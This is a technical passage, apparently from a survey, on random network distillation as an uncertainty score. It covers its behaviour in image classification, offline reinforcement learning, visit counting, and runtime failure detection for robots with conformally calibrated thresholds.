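Ciosek and colleagues used the same architecture and training settings for all methods, which left the predictors fitting poorly, with a training error of 0.57 on the full training set of 20,000 images. To see how the method behaves when the predictors fit well, they also trained on only 75 images, which reduced the training error to 0.03. Random targets beat the other methods more clearly in this run. Neither run matches the conditions of the concentration result, which requires a good fit on an ever-growing data set.

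Ciosek and colleagues also plotted the classifier's accuracy on images whose uncertainty was below a given level, and found that accuracy generally rose as that level was lowered. The test set contained all ten classes, so a classifier trained on four would get every image from the other six wrong. Suppose all classes are equally common and it labels 90% of images from the four training classes correctly. Its overall accuracy is then 36%, and removing the withheld classes raises this to 90%. The rise in accuracy is therefore largely further evidence that withheld classes get high uncertainty scores. The paper calls this relationship between accuracy and uncertainty calibration, but it doesn't require a score of 0.2 to correspond to a squared error of 0.2.

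A final experiment varied the scale of the targets' initial weights. The AUROC was fairly stable across scales within about one order of magnitude, although such rescaling can change the posterior variance enormously. Because the AUROC barely responds to these changes, it can't show whether the level of the estimated uncertainty is right.

### A direct test of the inequality

Testing the inequality requires a problem small enough for an exact posterior variance. One could run the test in four steps.

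1. Choose a kernel, 20 training inputs and 200 test inputs.
2. Draw 10,000 targets from the GP with that kernel. Each is a list of 220 jointly Gaussian values, so this step needs no network.
3. Train a predictor on each target's 20 training values and record its squared error at every test input.
4. Compute the posterior variance with the matrix formula and count the test inputs at which the average error is lower.

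Step 4 has to average the squared errors because a single squared error falls below the posterior variance in 68% of draws, even when the predictor is perfect. Counting individual errors would therefore make a correct theorem look false. With 10,000 targets, the average has a relative standard deviation of about 1.4%, so an average 5% below the posterior variance would be hard to attribute to chance.

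The theorem already covers this version, so running it mainly tests the code. The open empirical question is what happens when finite random networks replace the GP draws but the comparison still uses the GP's posterior variance. To test this, one could vary the target networks' width and increase the number of training inputs until it far exceeds the number of hidden units. If ordinary trained predictors can exploit a target's finite size, their average error should eventually fall below the GP's posterior variance at some test inputs.

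Nobody seems to have published such a count. In the closest experiments, Zanger and colleagues compared RND's error with the variance of an ensemble, and Jeong and colleagues correlated their score with a computed residual variance. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the scores are conservative, because halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Can RND recognise unfamiliar actions?

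In offline reinforcement learning, where the score serves as a penalty, two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether it can even rank inputs correctly.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) subtract the penalty from the estimated value of the agent's next action rather than from the reward. An agent learns an action's value from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next action. The first action comes from the recorded data, so its penalty is close to zero and subtracting it from the reward has little effect. The next action may not be in the data, and its estimated value may be far too high.

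They then checked whether RND could supply the penalty. Using recordings of a simulated two-legged walker, they compared the scores of recorded actions with those of random actions, actions shuffled between states, and recorded actions with added noise. They found that the scores barely differed, and suggested that RND might depend on images, from which random convolutional networks are known to extract meaningful features.

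They switched to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an action and then reconstructs it, and used its reconstruction error as the penalty. This error separated the recorded actions from the others. The resulting agent averaged 50.3 on 12 locomotion data sets, compared with 52.3 for CQL, a leading method at the time. On tasks with a simulated hand, it averaged 42.6 and CQL averaged 40.3.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the check on the same walker data in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023). They found that RND did separate recorded actions from random and noisy ones, about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. Their target and predictor both had four layers, whereas the predictor in the earlier group's public code had two fewer layers than the target. They could not confirm that the published result used those settings, so they left open why the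 two results differed.

A small predictor would explain the first result, because underfitting raises the scores of familiar inputs towards those of unfamiliar ones. Underfitting doesn't lower any expected score below the posterior variance, so the failure Rezaeifar and colleagues observed is compatible with conservativeness.

### A good score can be hard to minimise

An agent using plain RND still did worse than CQL, even though its scores separated the actions. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that the agent could not find actions with low penalties. To test this, they removed the estimated values from training, so the agent was trained only to reduce the penalty and earn a standard bonus for varied actions. It should then have learned to copy the recorded actions, which have the lowest penalties.

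With most target architectures, the penalty stayed well above its level for recorded actions, and the agent's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones during training.

The exception was a target that combined states and actions through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). Instead of joining the state and action into one input, this design feeds the action through the network and uses the state $s$ to rescale and shift its hidden values $h$:

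$$f(h,s)=\gamma(s)\odot h+\beta(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are functions of the state, and $\odot$ multiplies corresponding entries. With this target, the agent reduced the penalty and learned to imitate the recorded behaviour.

The predictor's architecture also affected the agent's score. Nikulin and colleagues kept the FiLM target fixed and tried four ways of combining states and actions in the predictor's first layer. The agent's average score over six data sets was 89.6 when the predictor joined the two inputs and 99.9 when it used a bilinear layer, which multiplies state and action features. The final method performed about as well as EDAC, which can need an ensemble of up to 50 value networks.

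The theorem can't predict these differences because it bounds the expected score at each input separately, while an agent that follows gradients depends on how the score changes between inputs. Changing the target to FiLM also changes the prior, so the scores before and after are conservative relative to Bayesian posteriors under different priors.

Unlike Ciosek and colleagues, Nikulin and colleagues did not make the predictor larger than the target, because larger predictors sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs. Such a match gives a low uncertainty score, which can mean that the prior itself allows confident extrapolation, or that the predictor is inferring the finite target from the target's values on the training inputs.

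### Should the score count visits?

Besides uneven scores before training, Yang and colleagues report a "final" inconsistency, in which RND's scores after training don't reflect how often each input occurred. Their distributional version of RND addresses this second ranking problem. They argue that the score should shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. On their toy data set, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that ideal was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for their method. Each figure has a reported spread of about 0.04, so the improvement is uncertain.

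Their method estimates the visit count $n$ from the randomness of its training. After $n$ visits, the best prediction is the average of $n$ outputs from randomly chosen targets. The variance of this average around the mean of all the targets is $v/n$, where $v$ is the variance among the targets, so dividing the predictor's observed deviation by $v$ gives an estimate of $1/n$. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the set of targets with a normal distribution and draws a new target output from it at each visit.

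When a Bayesian observes a frozen target without noise, the first visit to an input reveals the target's value there, so the posterior variance drops to zero and later visits add nothing. The number of visits matters only if the observations are noisy. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance after $n$ visits is $1/(n+1)$, and its square root is close to $1/\sqrt n$ for large $n$. Switching between targets introduces noise of this kind. RND's final inconsistency is therefore a departure from the ideal for noisy observations, and doesn't show that its scores fall below the noise-free posterior variance.

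### Predicting robot failures

Robots that learn from human demonstrations often fail in situations unlike those demonstrated. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine scores for detecting such failures, including RND. Its framework, FAIL-Detect, trains the RND predictor only on successful demonstrations, with the robot's observations and planned actions as inputs. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies during a run.

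The experiments covered four simulated tasks, each under normal conditions and with a camera that moved 10 centimetres during the run. They also covered two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. With two measures of accuracy, this gave 16 comparisons in simulation and 12 on the real robot.

RND was among the three best scores in 10 of the 16 simulated comparisons and 8 of the 12 real ones, but it came first in only two, both simulated. The score that came first most often, in nine simulated comparisons and seven real ones, was from a network that estimates how likely each observation is under the training data.

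*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a system that combines RND with a measure of uncertainty about the robot's next actions. At each step, FIPER samples many action sequences and computes their entropy, which is high when they scatter widely instead of clustering around a few plans. It sums each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

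The table shows averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector flags and the share of successes that it does not flag. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum run length.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' density score | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| RND | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Action entropy | 0.74 | 0.25 |
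| RND and action entropy together | 0.78 | 0.30 |

RND gave the earliest warnings of the four, but it also reacted to new situations that the robot could handle. In a task with a T-shaped block, its balanced accuracy was 0.55, barely above chance. Requiring a second sign of trouble removed many of these false alarms. A robot can fail when epistemic uncertainty is low and succeed when it is high, so even an exact posterior variance would be an imperfect failure detector.

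FIPER's target and predictor both take their inputs from the robot's trained image encoder. Sharing this encoder gives the predictor no information about the target's random weights, so it doesn't break the information condition. But it restricts the prior to functions of the encoder's output. If the encoder produces the same output for a glass cup and a plastic cup, neither the posterior variance nor the score can distinguish them.

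A robot can also use the score to decide when to ask for help. In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024), an expert takes over when RND marks a state as unfamiliar, and keeps control for a minimum time to avoid short, frequent interventions. The predictor then also trains on the new data. This corrects scores that are too high, but a state whose score is too low never triggers a request, so selecting low scores remains a problem.

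### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

FAIL-Detect and FIPER set a threshold on the score with conformal prediction, which uses scores from past successful runs to limit false alarms. They don't interpret the score as a variance.

In the simplest version, one records the highest score in each of $M$ successful calibration runs. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, where

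$$k=\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose $M=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, so that $k=49$. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

This argument doesn't require a GP, a wide network or a well-trained predictor. Rescaling all the scores rescales the threshold too, so the alarms stay the same. But the guarantee covers only successful runs. A detector that gave each run a random score would satisfy the guarantee but catch only about 4% of failures in this example.

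The two guarantees therefore concern opposite errors. Conservativeness sets a lower bound on the expected score where the posterior variance is high, while conformal prediction limits how often a successful run raises a false alarm. Neither guarantees that the detector catches a minimum share of failures, because a robot can fail in a situation that closely resembles the training data, where the score can be low.

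The robot experiments don't always meet the assumptions of the conformal guarantee, including the need for enough calibration runs. With $M$ runs, the highest finite threshold is the largest score in any of them, which a new successful run exceeds with probability up to $1/(M+1)$. A 5% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 runs. On the real robot, Xu and colleagues used 12 to 23 runs, depending on the experiment, to set the width of their threshold band. With 12 runs, the best possible guarantee is 1/13, or 7.7%. FIPER used 10 successful runs for each real task, which allows a guarantee of 9.1% at best, although the experiments averaged results over nominal rates from 1% to 10%.

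The guarantee also assumes that the predictor hasn't trained on the calibration runs. FIPER used the same runs for training and calibration, and acknowledges that its proof requires separate sets. A predictor usually has lower errors on runs it has trained on, so the threshold may be too low and new successful runs may raise more alarms than the guarantee allows.

The threshold must also account for the whole run. FIPER's best overall results came from a threshold set separately at each time step, which the guarantee does not cover. If a successful run had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at each of 20 steps, it would raise a false alarm 64% of the time, though the real figure is lower because scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar. With the per-step threshold, the combined detector caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. A conformal band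 that covers the whole run caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs. The test included successes under changed conditions, so the 16% doesn't contradict the guarantee.

Changed conditions are the hardest case for conformal thresholds. Xu and colleagues calibrated on normal runs, then tested the real robot with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Most methods raised many more false alarms, and some flagged almost every successful run. Calibrating on successful runs from the changed setting helped, but an operator must know that the setting has changed and collect enough of those runs.
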